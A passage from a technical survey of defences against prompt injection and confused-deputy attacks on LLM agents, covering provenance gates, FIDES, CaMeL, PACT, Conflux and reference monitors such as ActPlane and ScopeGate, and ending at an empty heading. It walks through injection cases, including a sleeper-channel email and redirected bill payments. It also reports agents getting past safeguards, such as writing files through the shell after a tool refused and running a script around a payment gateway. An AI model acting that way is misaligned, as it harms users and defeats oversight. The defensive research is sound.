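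Miller's rule is consistent with the proof because the two sides define a confused deputy differently. In the value attack, the deputy amplifies no rights, but the attacker controls what it writes. Under Karp's definition, a deputy is confused only if somebody else designates the resource. When Douglas Crockford gave the example of a deputy that hands over its private key because a criminal asks for it, Karp answered that this wasn't a confused deputy. By the same test, an assistant that pays the right company the wrong amount isn't one either.

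Capability researchers don't always agree on what counts as a confused deputy. In *Is this a confused deputy?* (2025), they discussed a case in which Alice asks Bob which file to write and Bob names a harmful one. One participant called Bob a malicious trustee. Raoul Duke argued that Alice had asked for the instructions, so she had both the chance and the responsibility to check them. An assistant that opens an email to find out what to pay is in Alice's position, except that the attacker is trying to mislead the model that does the checking.

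Karp's narrower definition is useful because it identifies a problem that capabilities solve. But Alice loses £13.80 under either definition, so a designer who wants to protect her money has to deal with value attacks, whatever they are called.

### A program that mixes all its inputs

Miller's confidence in normal deputies seems reasonable for conventional code. A programmer decides which parts of the program use each capability, and a number from an email goes only where the code sends it. A language model has no such structure, because any part of the text it reads can affect any part of its output.

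Full tracking can still handle this, but only crudely. If every item the model has read may have influenced its next tool call, the call's label can be no higher than the lowest of their labels. A single email from a stranger lowers it to the stranger's level. In the small language, the label goes back up when a branch ends, but text in a model's context can keep affecting everything the model produces. After that email, the system would therefore have to refuse every protected action unless someone endorsed the action.

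Explicit-only tracking would allow more, but inside a model there is no explicit copy step to follow. If "98" appears in a payment request, the model may have copied it from the bill, calculated it from a meter reading or made it up. Software outside the model can follow values it copies itself, and some provenance systems for agents rely on this.

Giving the model capabilities doesn't necessarily make it one of Miller's normal deputies either. Agent software typically gives a model a list of tools, and the model picks one by writing its name. If the tools are "pay from household account" and "pay from employer's account", the software has built Leslie's map, and an attacker whose email influences the model can affect which entry the model chooses.

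### Gallo's causal rule

Nicola Gallo, whose *Proof-of-Continuity* supplied the four-part definition of a confused deputy, proposes that authority should follow the chain of causes itself. Gallo (2026), in *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis*, a preprint dated 2 October, treats a run of a system as a set of events, such as an email arriving, a model choosing an action or a bank making a payment. An arrow joins one event to another when the first contributed to the second. Each event e has a set C(e) of the things it may do. Two rules apply to ordinary steps:

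```
one cause:        C(e) ⊆ C(cause)
several causes:   C(e) ⊆ C(cause 1) ∩ C(cause 2) ∩ ...
```

So authority may not grow along an arrow. An event with several causes may do only what every one of them could do.

Suppose Alice's assistant is allowed to read her mail and send messages. It starts one sub-agent with only the right to read and another with only the right to send. The first finds the electricity bill, the second drafts a message to Alice's flatmate, and the assistant combines their work into an email that quotes the bill.

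```
assistant at the start    {read, send}
reading branch            {read}
sending branch            {send}
where they meet           {read} ∩ {send} = ∅
```

The combined step has no permissions, so it can't send the email, even though both branches came from an assistant with both rights and the program still has both capabilities in memory. An ordinary program would have the union, {read, send}, which is what an attacker needs to make it mail out Alice's private messages. Under Gallo's rule, anyone who wants to combine the two rights has to authorize that as a separate, visible event.

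The proof that this excludes confused deputies is short. Suppose a request q leads through ordinary steps to an effect e that needs some privilege p:

1. Authority never grows along the way, so C(e) ⊆ C(q).
2. The system allows the effect only if p is in C(e), so p must also be in C(q).
3. In a confused-deputy attack, the request lacks the privilege, so p is not in C(q).

Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so no such attack can succeed. The argument does not depend on how the request influenced the effect. It therefore applies to all four programs of Rajani and colleagues, which are four kinds of path from a cause to an effect, and to paths of any length. If the assistant saves a line from an email in its notes and acts on it a month later, the email is still a cause of that action.

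The proof depends on two demanding premises. The record of causes must be complete, including influence that passed through files, databases, queues and timers, and Gallo states that the theorem doesn't cover a cause missing from the record. The system must also check every protected effect against C(e) before it happens. Rajani and colleagues could guarantee both because in their language every influence is visible in the code and every write passes through their rules. Gallo leaves both to whoever builds the system, and the preprint reports no implementation.

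Given those premises, the theorem follows almost directly from the definitions. It is more useful as a clear statement of what a safe system must do than as evidence that anyone can build one. Abadi and Fournet's execution-history system already had a similar structure. A program's rights shrank automatically to those shared by all the code that had run, and only an explicit operation could restore them.

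Gallo also acknowledges that the causal rule is weaker than full tracking in one respect. If every cause of an action already has the right to trigger it, the rule allows the action, however much an untrusted source influenced the details. Suppose Alice arranges with her bank that emails from the electricity company have the right to trigger payments of up to £100 a month. An attacker who breaks into the company's email account could then request £98, and the causal rule would allow it. Full tracking would block the payment because the amount came from someone who ranks below Alice.

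Without an arrangement like that, the rule is very strict. The payment depends on Alice's request, which carries the right to pay the electricity company, and on an email whose sender may only deliver mail. The request and the email have no rights in common, so the system also refuses the genuine £84.20 payment until someone authorizes the combination. A complete record for a language model would also need an arrow from everything in its context to everything it does next. If an assistant opened a shop's newsletter while looking for the bill, it could then do nothing the shop isn't allowed to do.

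## Provenance rules in agent systems

Gallo's rule needs a complete record of causes and a check before every protected action. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) specifies both for agents that run all day on their owner's computer, such as OpenClaw and Hermes Agent. These agents read email and group chats, keep a long-term memory, write new skills for themselves and schedule jobs, all under the owner's identity.

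Maloyan and Namiot call an attack a sleeper channel when the agent stores the attacker's content and acts on it later. In their main example, the attacker emails a tip about a "daily health-check" that includes a web address he controls. The agent summarizes the email in its memory and keeps the address. Days later the owner says, "set up that daily health-check we got the email about", and the agent schedules a job that reports to the attacker's address. OpenClaw lets only the owner schedule jobs, but this rule doesn't stop the attack because the owner did ask for the job.

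### How the gate decides

Their gate sits between the model and its tools. It works in four steps:

1. **Tag.** When anything enters the agent, software outside the model attaches a source tag that names the channel, the sender and the device. The owner decides which senders and devices to trust. Trusting a whole channel would be too crude, since a stranger can write to the same inbox as a friend.
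2. **Combine.** Anything made from several items gets the union of their tags. A summary of two emails has the tags of both.
3. **Collect.** When the model proposes an action, the software lists its causal inputs. These include everything that has appeared in the model's context since the session began, such as earlier messages, tool results, memories and skills. They also include the text of the tool call itself, which inherits all those tags, so the model can't remove a tag by rewording what it read.
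4. **Check.** The action runs only if every tag belongs to a trusted source or the owner has approved that exact action.

In symbols, τ(x) is the set of tags an item x received on entry, Π(x) is the set it has accumulated, and T is the set of trusted tags:

```
item made from b1 ... bn:   Π = τ(b1) ∪ Π(b1) ∪ ... ∪ τ(bn) ∪ Π(bn)
action a:                   Π(a) = union of τ(x) ∪ Π(x) over all causal inputs x
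allow a only if:            Π(a) ⊆ T,  or the owner has approved a
```

The gate covers actions whose effects leave the agent's process, outlast the session or change something another person will read. Sending a message and installing a skill both count. The gate refuses an action if the software can't list every causal input or if any input has no tag.

Approving an exact action requires a way to identify it. The gate computes a digest, which is a short fingerprint made with a hash function:

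```
digest = SHA-256(kind of action, causal inputs, arguments, target, owner's device)
```

Changing the amount from £84.20 to £98 changes the request's digest, so Alice's approval of one payment doesn't cover the other. Before computing the digest, the software fills in default values and puts the request in a standard form, so two ways of writing the same request produce the same digest.

An approval contains this digest, an expiry time, the approver's identity and a single-use random number. The gate marks the number as used before the action runs, much as the bank records a used macaroon. The approval comes from a separate device over a channel that the model can't write to. Because the digest also covers the causal inputs, if the assistant opens another email after Alice approves, it needs a new approval even for the same payment.

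Maloyan and Namiot prove that every action the gate allows either had only trusted sources or had a fresh approval for that exact action. The proof has seven assumptions:

| Assumption | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Mediation | Every read or write of a tracked item passes through one of the gate's ten checkpoints |
| Tags | Tags come from authenticated sources, and the model can't edit them |
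| Causal inputs | The list of causal inputs is complete, or else the gate refuses |
| Channel | Approvals arrive only over the separate channel |
| Authentic approvals | The software itself verifies who issued each approval, for example by checking a signature |
| One use | The record of used numbers is permanent, and two simultaneous actions can't use the same number |
| Hashing | Nobody can find two actions with the same digest, and the software always encodes an action the same way |

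The last four concern approvals, and well-understood cryptography can provide most of what they require. The first three concern provenance and are much the same as the premises of Gallo's theorem, but they are harder to satisfy in a program that can run other programs.

### The scheduled-job probe

A simpler defence would be to show the model where each item came from and ask it to be careful. OpenClaw already does something like this by putting markers around outside content and adding a security warning. Maloyan and Namiot gave an unnamed reasoning model that warning, the memory note with the attacker's address, and the owner's request for the health check. In 19 of 20 trials, the model scheduled a job that reported to the attacker, and in the other it returned an empty request. A two-stage version produced the attacker's outcome in 7 of 10 trials.

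These are small numbers from one model, and without trials that left out the warning, nobody can tell whether it helped a little. A human assistant might well have done the same as the model, since the owner asked for the job described in the email and the email contained the address. Warnings are weak in cases like this because the model is warned to distrust the same email that the owner has asked it to use.

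When Maloyan and Namiot replayed the same job in simulated software, the gate blocked it, as the rule requires. Their code implements five of the ten checkpoints and covers only the scheduling path. They did not measure the gate's effect in a deployed agent or count the legitimate tasks it would block. They plan a study with at least 200 runs per condition and 50 ordinary tasks.

### The honest payment

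For Alice's electricity bill, the causal inputs are her request, the email and the tool call that the model wrote after reading both. The email's tag isn't on her trusted list, so the gate stops the correct payment of £84.20 along with the two false ones, as Gallo's rule does.

Alice can check the amount and approve the correct payment by hand. If she instead added the electricity company to her trusted senders, the £84.20 payment would go through as long as the assistant had read nothing else from an untrusted source. But this trust covers more than payments. An email from the company could also lead the assistant to install a skill or schedule a job, and an attacker who broke into the company's email account would gain the same control over the assistant.

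Security researchers call the mark that untrusted data leaves "taint", and they call its spread to harmless actions "over-tainting". Taint can only accumulate, so if a system tracks it for the whole context, reading a single shop newsletter taints the rest of the session. Long-term memory makes this worse, because an old note carries its taint into each new session that uses it.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) measured how much a provenance rule reduces task completion. An ordinary agent using GPT-4o completed 98.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks when nobody was attacking it. Completion fell to 37.5% when they gave the agent's whole context a single label and blocked consequential actions once the agent had read anything untrusted.

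Several newer defences are meant to track influence in finer detail. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes some systems that separate planning from outside data and others that check the origin of individual arguments.

### FIDES

Whole-context tracking fails because the same model reads the email and makes the decisions. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, separates reading from decision-making where it can.

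Every piece of data in FIDES has two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and data that combines trusted and untrusted sources counts as untrusted. The other lists who may read it. If Alice and her flatmate may read one document, and Alice and her accountant may read another, only Alice may read a summary of both.

When a tool returns something less trusted than the current context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name to another tool without seeing the contents. If it needs something extracted, it can ask a second, quarantined model that has no tools. Simon Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 as the "dual LLM" pattern. For Alice's bill, the steps could be:

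```
1. read_email("electricity bill")               →  #email
2. query_llm("find the amount due", #email)     →  #amount
3. pay(electricity company, #amount)
```

The planner never receives the email. The decision to pay and the choice of payee come from Alice's request, so both are trusted, assuming the bank already has the company's account number. An instruction hidden in the bill can cause the quarantined model to wrongly return £98, but it can't redirect the money or make the planner call another tool.

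The amount is still untrusted, and the designer has to choose a rule for it:

| Rule for the amount | True bill, £84.20 | Inflated bill, £98 |
|---|---|---|
| It may come from the email | allowed | allowed |
| It must come from a trusted source | refused | refused |

Neither rule distinguishes the two bills, since they have the same provenance. But FIDES limits the problem to one number, which is an improvement on blocking everything the assistant does after opening its mail. The designer could accept the number and cap it at £100.

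The planner sometimes needs information from an email. An assistant that should pay only overdue bills, for example, has to check whether a bill is overdue. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer and show that answer to the planner. A designer may decide that one bit is too small to carry an injected instruction, but the attacker can still control the bit. This is the implicit influence that Rajani and colleagues found so hard to stop. Costa and colleagues accept it. Their proof covers the data an agent passes on but not what someone could learn from its choice of steps, because a stronger guarantee would forbid too much. The planner can also read a variable in full, but its context then becomes untrusted.

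In the AgentDojo tests, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, by the researchers' corrected count. Against FIDES with its policy checks turned off, 21 succeeded, because the planner could open untrusted variables and then continue normally. With the checks on, none succeeded. The benchmark's own scoring counted three successes, but the researchers inspected them and judged that none was real.

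The cost in completed tasks, with GPT-4o and no attack, was still large:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| One label for the whole context, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Travel is the exception because the policies let most travel tools run in an untrusted context, as long as no private information leaks. On travel tasks, FIDES only made the agent's job harder.

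Some of these losses come from the model. GPT-4o confused variable names and made unnecessary calls. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Models have improved a lot since then, so these losses are probably smaller now. A better model won't recover the rest, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES blocks this because it looks exactly like an injection.

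The result of zero successful attacks also depends on how the researchers labelled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, which left the amounts and dates of bank transactions as trusted. In one task, the user asks the agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a large amount and changed the password without opening the untrusted description, and no policy blocked the change. But anyone who sends money to an account chooses the amount, so in real life a stranger could have caused that change. Designers who label real data won't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

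### Endorsing data once

Microsoft researchers Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues later argued in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that such tables put tracking at an unfair disadvantage. In practice, agents often ask a person before each consequential action. An unprotected agent's score doesn't count these interruptions, while a protected agent has to finish the task without any. The researchers instead counted how often an agent would need to ask a person. Even simple labels lowered that number by a factor of up to 1.5 on AgentDojo with no loss in completed tasks, because the agent had to ask only about actions that the policy didn't already allow.

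PRUDENTIA, an agent built on FIDES, gives its planner the labels and policies so that the planner can avoid opening untrusted variables unnecessarily. PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action that follows from it. For example, if the planner opens an email containing a to-do list with ten jobs, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve ten actions. If the user endorses the email first, they only have to answer one question. PRUDENTIA needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions than FIDES and completed up to 9% more tasks without any.

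Endorsement reduces over-tainting by treating more data as trusted. When Alice endorses an email, the planner reads all of it as trusted, including any hidden text she didn't notice. An approval in Maloyan and Namiot's gate covers only one payment of one amount, so a mistaken approval does less damage. Kolluri and colleagues also counted interventions in runs without attacks and assumed the person would say yes, so they didn't measure how well people would spot a bad email.

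### CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates planning from reading more strictly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes its parts from a security company's viewpoint. A privileged model takes the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model handles untrusted content. As the plan runs, the system labels each value with its origin and with access information, and a policy function checks those labels before every tool call.

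CaMeL calls these labels "capabilities", which is confusing because they aren't capabilities in Hardy's sense. A CaMeL label is attached to data and restricts what a program may do with that data. A program that holds the amount £98 and its label gains no right to pay anyone. The labels are much closer to Maloyan and Namiot's source tags.

Kolluri and colleagues note that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return. The planner in FIDES can read those results, subject to the restrictions that follow from doing so. CaMeL is well suited to "Find the electricity bill and pay it" because the steps are the same whatever the email contains. It is not well suited to "Deal with today's email" because the steps depend on what the email says.

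According to Tallam and Miller, CaMeL's default policy refuses any tool call whose arguments contain untrusted data, even indirectly. That would again stop the £84.20 payment. They report that CaMeL completes 67% of AgentDojo's tasks under this policy, and they blame many of the failures on treating every untrusted input as equally risky. They would let an agent read public data after a basic check and keep the strictest checks for actions such as wire transfers.

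Labels on values don't track information that escapes in other ways. If a plan fetches a web page once for each unit of a secret number, anyone who can count the requests learns the number, even though the plan never sends it.

### PACT

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li et al., 2026) proposes leaving the email in the model's context and checking each argument of the tool call separately. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to her boss. The page has to influence the body of the message but should not affect who receives it.

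Fan and colleagues prove that a rule for the whole call can't distinguish the legitimate message from an attack in which the page also supplies the recipient. Both calls contain data from the page, so a monitor that blocks every such call stops the legitimate message, and one that permits them lets the attack through.

Their system, PACT, gives each tool a contract that assigns a role to every argument. The role determines how trustworthy the argument's source has to be:

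| Role | Examples | Least trusted source allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Target | recipient, web address, account | the user |
| Command | shell command, database change | the user or trusted software, depending on the tool |
| Credential | password, access key | trusted software |
| Content | message body, report | anyone |
| Selector | search filter, item number | depends on the tool |
| Control | settings such as "overwrite" | a cautious default |

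When the agent combines values, the result keeps all their sources and gets the lowest of their trust levels. These labels carry over from step to step, so an account number from an email is still labeled as coming from the email after the agent summarizes and reformats it. When Fan and colleagues stopped PACT from carrying labels over between steps in a controlled test, its security fell from 100% to 80%.

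For Alice's bill, the account is a target, so PACT blocks the attacker's account number, which came from the email. It also blocks the company's genuine number if this is the first bill and the bank doesn't have that number yet. The amount doesn't clearly fit any of the roles. The £98 payment passes if a developer makes the amount content, but the £84.20 payment fails if he gives it the same rule as a target. FIDES left the same choice open.

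FIDES can apply different rules to different arguments of the same call. In an example from Costa and colleagues, it requires a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted message. Fan and colleagues, who contrast PACT with FIDES, are therefore not quite right that FIDES judges whole calls. PACT adds a standard set of roles and a way to draft contracts automatically from tool descriptions. It also lets the planning model read everything, which makes more tasks possible.

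Once the planner has read everything, the software can only infer where a value came from. PACT first looks for an exact match with something the user wrote or a tool returned, then for an obvious transformation of one. If the source of a target or command is still unclear, PACT treats it as untrusted. For less sensitive arguments, it uses another language model to infer the source.

Finding a value in a source doesn't show why the model chose it. Suppose Alice writes, "Pay this from the household account, not my employer's account", and gives both numbers. A hidden instruction in the bill then causes the model to use the employer's account. PACT's matching rule would still attribute that number to Alice because it appears in her message. Fan and colleagues' guarantee excludes a similar kind of attack, in which the model picks a dangerous tool and fills in only trusted values.

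*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that looks for less direct kinds of influence, such as text that the model has reworded or that affects which tool it chooses later. NeuroTaint audits offline, so it could help Alice find out what happened but would not stop the payment.

### How well PACT worked

Fan and colleagues first tested PACT on 17 small scenarios in which they supplied the correct source of every value, and PACT got every scenario right. When it had to infer roles and sources on 20 real MCP tools, it got 87.1% of the roles and 77.4% of the sources right.

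They then ran the automatic version on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks and on 27 attack tasks. These are the results for the three models they call the strongest:

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | CaMeL | PACT | Successful attacks, no defence → PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% | 1 → 0 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% | 1 → 0 of 27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% | 3 → 0 of 27 |

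The paper reports security as percentages, and the difference between 96.3% and 100% is a single attack. The unprotected models resisted nearly every attack, so this test can't show much about how well PACT stops attacks. For two other models, Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus, the paper gives PACT's security as 96.3% in one place and 100% in another.

The figures for completed tasks are more useful. PACT's completion rate was 4 to 14 percentage points lower than with no defence, and CaMeL's was 16 to 29 points lower. This supports the claim that checking arguments separately blocks fewer legitimate tasks. The exact gap is less certain, because the other systems did much worse in these tests than in others. CaMeL's scores are less than half the 67% that Tallam and Miller report. FIDES allowed as many attacks as no defence, or one more, although it stopped every attack in its designers' tests. The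 tests used different models, and Fan and colleagues may also have run versions of the systems that differed from the originals.

PACT also tolerated scattered mistakes in its contracts fairly well. In a controlled test, it kept 88% security with half the roles wrong at random and some general safety policies still in place. Security fell to 40% when Fan and colleagues labelled every target as content. Misunderstanding one kind of argument in every tool is therefore more dangerous than making occasional careless mistakes. They were most worried about developers marking a tool's output as more trustworthy than it is, because nothing later in the system corrects that mistake.

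### When the record is wrong

In *Conflux*, Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026) examine what happens to a provenance guarantee when the record behind it is false. Conflux allows an action only if every principal who influenced it has permission to perform it. Provenance determines which principals to check, and Conflux looks up their permissions in the organization's existing access-control system, which can be an ordinary list or policy.

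In one example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record with the status given in a report by Ben. Both have influenced the update, so it goes ahead only if both are allowed to change customer records. This rule is more flexible than Maloyan and Namiot's single set of trusted sources, because Ben can be allowed to influence customer records but not payments.

Like Gallo's rule, though, Conflux would refuse Alice's £84.20 payment unless she gave the electricity company permission to make payments from her account. That permission would apply to payments in general, so the £98 payment would also be allowed unless a separate rule checked the amount.

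Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that their rule prevents people from using an agent to exceed their own permissions. The proof assumes that the record includes everyone who influenced the action, and they give two ways this assumption can fail.

Copying can remove an author from the record. If Ava pastes an attacker's text into a new document, the system records her as its only author, so the text could lead the agent to do things the attacker had no right to request. The same problem arises if Alice copies the account number from a false bill into a note for her assistant. To prevent this, the system has to record every source's authors as authors of the new document, which it can't do if the copying happens somewhere it doesn't monitor.

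The second failure can happen without any false text. Suppose the electricity company sends Alice a bill for £98 by mistake and then a correction to £84.20. Someone who controls her mail gateway delivers the bill and holds back the correction. The assistant pays £98 based on a genuine email with an accurate tag. The person at the gateway caused the overpayment but wrote nothing, so a record of authors doesn't include him. Conflux's proof doesn't cover this case unless the record also names whoever controls which messages get through.

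A record can also name too many people. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt compared three ways of keeping it on 351 small symbolic cases. In 208 of them the agent could complete the task safely, and in 48 it was open to attack:

| Who the record names | Average number of people | Safe tasks refused | Vulnerable cases in which the attack got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the person who made the request | 1.00 | 0 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
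| Everyone who might have written the data | 8.62 | 35 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
| The people who actually contributed | 3.08 | 0 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

The second row gives the results for a system that knows only who could edit a shared document, and the third for one that authenticates each contribution. Better records removed all the unnecessary refusals in these cases, so vague records can cause over-tainting, as strict rules can. The comparison did not use a language model, and the wider tests of Conflux on AgentDojo involved only reading data, so they give no evidence that it stops harmful actions in practice.

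Tracking authorship more precisely wouldn't get Alice's bill paid either, because the electricity company really is one of the contributors. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt suggest another way to limit over-tainting: planning the order in which an agent reads and acts, since reading something new can only reduce what the agent may do. An assistant with several jobs could finish one before opening the email for the next, or read a newsletter in a separate process whose results never reach the payment. They have worked this out for small formal models, but not for a working agent. This approach would keep the newsletter from blocking the electricity payment, but it wouldn't remove the conflict within the payment itself, which needs both Alice's authority and the company's figure.

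## Whether every action can be checked

An access-control list, a capability or a provenance rule can stop a bad payment only if the payment passes through the component that applies it, called the reference monitor. Maloyan and Namiot's proof, for instance, assumes that every read or write of a tracked item passes through one of their checkpoints.

### Anderson's requirements

Anderson wrote the 1972 report of a panel that advised the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel assumed that one of them might be hostile and able to write his own programs. It set these requirements for a monitor that could withstand him:

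1. The monitor must be tamper-proof.
2. It must always be invoked. If a system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the other two requirements as well.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

A commercial system of the time failed all three requirements for a reference monitor. On Honeywell's 635 computer, the hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. To read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, which mostly ran with that hardware check suspended. GCOS III contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it, so it did not qualify as the monitor itself.

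Modern agents fail in similar ways. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which use a language model to write code and run commands on a developer's computer. In some tests, the researchers replaced the model with a script that issued tool calls. This showed what the surrounding software would block regardless of what a model decided.

Some actions ran without triggering the checks. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder, but a shell command could write to the same place. When a real model had the task, it wrote the file through the shell in all five runs. In four of those runs, the file tool had already refused. With approvals switched off, a shell command got through in all three products. Codex CLI's default mode does better because the operating system enforces its sandbox.

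The checks weren't tamper-proof either. With approvals off, each of the three agents could edit its own settings file, although Li and colleagues didn't test whether the product then obeyed the new settings. All three also accepted a forged entry in a saved session as a message from the user.

Claude Code and Codex CLI can ask a second language model to approve actions. Actions were blocked in every test where this model's reply was missing or garbled, as they should be. But the model reads text that the agent controls, and nobody can analyse a large language model completely, so it fails the third requirement by a wide margin. Li and colleagues didn't try to trick the model into approving something harmful.

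### Where the monitor can sit

| Place | Effects it can see | Information about the task | What passes around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Whatever the model considers before acting | Everything the model has read, including an attacker's text | Anything the model does despite the rule |
| Agent framework | Tool calls made through the framework | The user's request and the conversation | What a tool does after it starts |
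| Tool gateway | Calls to the tool servers behind it, with their values | The call and any stored record of the task | Shell commands and direct connections |
| Operating system | File, process and network operations, including those of programs that a tool starts | Very little | Changes inside remote services |
| Service that owns the resource | Every request for that resource, by any route | Whatever the request or token contains | Everything at other services |

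The prompt contains the most information but has the least power to enforce anything. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the instruction files that 64 software projects give to coding agents. They found 1,361 rules, and 83% concerned something a computer could observe, such as a command or the contents of a file. But only 26% of those rules spelled out everything needed to enforce them. Most of the others depended on knowledge of the project, such as what "the full test suite" means, and 9% depended on the current task, as in "unless the user asks for it".

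A framework can supply some of that context in code, but its checks often run in the same process as the agent. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit as an example, and the toolkit's documentation describes this limit. The paper also points out that a framework can inspect the values passed to a tool but not what a program started by that tool will do.

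A gateway is a separate program between the agent and its tools. The one in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) identifies the operation and resource a call concerns, including the values that the policy restricts. The platform supplies the agent's identity, so an agent can't get a more lenient policy by claiming to be another agent in the call. But the evaluation covered only tool calls, and other kinds of MCP message need their own checks.

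An agent can bypass a gateway if it can reach the tool server another way. *Mandato* (2026) prevents this by having the servers accept connections only from the gateway's cryptographic identity. This works as long as no server also accepts an old password or key that the agent can find.

A monitor that checks system calls can cover much more of what happens on the machine, because programs need these calls to open files, start other programs and use the network. Zheng and colleagues built ActPlane, which does this on Linux, and compared it with checks on tool calls in 190 simulated coding sessions, of which 114 broke a rule. ActPlane detected 77% of the violations, and the tool-call checks detected 34% to 40%. The tool-call checks detected almost none of the violations hidden inside another program. ActPlane slowed the agents' work by 1.9% and a much heavier test by up to 8.4%.

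Two-thirds of those violations used a script or another indirect route, so the difference would be smaller for agents that mostly break rules directly. ActPlane also wrongly intervened in 18 of the 76 sessions in which the agent followed the rules. When ActPlane gave a reason for a refusal, the agent complied 98% of the time, compared with 31% when it gave none.

ActPlane lets agents write rules for themselves, which supplies the context it lacks. These rules help against honest mistakes but not against an attacker who controls the agent, so the important ones have to be in place before the agent starts. In a separate test, another model wrote such rules from task descriptions, and ActPlane stopped 78 of 106 unsafe actions. Some of the other 28, such as a change to a database, took place inside a service, where ActPlane couldn't detect them.

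*AgentBouncer* (2026) uses a language model to evaluate any unfamiliar system call in the context of the task. It can extend an approval to everything inside a folder, which saves time but makes a mistaken approval more harmful.

### The framework audit

Mellafe Zuvic examined the framework row of the table more closely. The audit distinguishes exposing a tool, which makes it available to the model, from authorizing a call, which decides whether a given user may make that call with those particular values at that moment.

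The audit traced a model's output through fixed versions of the public code until a tool ran. LangChain looks up the tool by name and runs it. Developers can attach functions that observe the call, but their return values don't stop it. LlamaIndex works in much the same way, and if the model names a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex reports this to the model. The Stripe Agent Toolkit has a list of permitted actions and a restricted key, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies. The audit didn't cover Stripe's remote server, which may add checks.

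The proposed fix, ScopeGate, is a short function outside the model:

```
tool not in the policy                          →  refuse
restricted value not on its allowed list        →  refuse
amount not a finite number from 0 to the limit  →  refuse
required payment key missing                    →  refuse
any error                                       →  refuse
otherwise                                       →  allow
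```

The payment key is a label that lets a service recognize a repeated request. ScopeGate's printed algorithm checks only that a key is present, so the service still has to reject any key it has already received. The lists and limits must come from a person or system that no model output can influence.

ScopeGate refused all 48 unauthorized calls in a fixed test set, which included altered account names and strange amounts. It also refused all 29 unauthorized calls from a model that had 40 attempts and was told the reason for each refusal. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in a small control test. The fixed tests exposed a mistake in an earlier version, which had accepted the special value "not a number" as an amount. Checking whether that value is above £100 always returns false, so a rule that refuses amounts above £100 doesn't refuse it.

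Such tests are good at finding mistakes but poor at showing that none remain. Anderson made the same point about teams that the military hired to break into computers, arguing that if a team fails, the system's security is still unknown.

Mellafe Zuvic also reports a companion test of 27 models, in which the 12 inexpensive ones attempted an unauthorized action in 60% of trials on average and the 15 leading ones in 19%. Some models in both groups did much worse than their group's average. A developer who can't afford the leading models therefore has a greater need for a check like ScopeGate.

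ScopeGate can run inside the application, in a separate program on the same machine, or at a central gateway. According to Mellafe Zuvic, it gives the same protection in all three places as long as every consequential call goes through it. But that condition is much harder to meet in some places than in others, and the tests used only the version inside the application.

### The bill at two checkpoints

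Suppose Alice's assistant normally pays through a gateway that applies ScopeGate's rules and allows payments only to the electricity company, with a limit of £100. The assistant can also run shell commands, and the gateway keeps the bank's access key on the same computer, under the same user account.

1. The false bill misleads the model, which asks the gateway to pay the attacker £84.20.
2. The gateway finds that the account isn't on the list and refuses.
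3. The model writes a short script that reads the key and sends the payment straight to the bank.
4. The bank recognizes the key and pays.

Step 3 is realistic. Li and colleagues found that, in all three products, one program could read secrets from the memory settings of another program running under the same user account. When they asked the agents to read such a secret, Codex CLI printed it in all five runs and Claude Code in four of five.

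Now suppose the monitor is in the operating system and its one rule is that only the gateway program may connect to the bank. It blocks the script's attempt to connect. But when the gateway makes a payment, the connection is encrypted, so the operating system can identify the right bank but can't read the account or the amount.

| Request | Gateway alone | Operating system alone |
|---|---|---|
| £84.20 to the company, through the tool | allows | allows |
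| £84.20 to the attacker, through the tool | refuses | allows |
| £98 to the company, through the tool | allows | allows |
| £84.20 to the attacker, through a script | never sees it | refuses |

With both monitors in place, no payment can reach the attacker by either route. The operating system's rule only has to force every payment through the monitor that has information about bills, so the rule itself doesn't need that information.

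The gateway's key also needs protection, for example by keeping it under another user account. Alice's bank could accept payments only from the gateway's own identity, as Mandato's tool servers do. The bank could also check the payee and amount itself, which would cover both routes without relying on Alice's computer. That check still couldn't stop the assistant from emailing her bank statements to a stranger.

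### Changes between the check and the action

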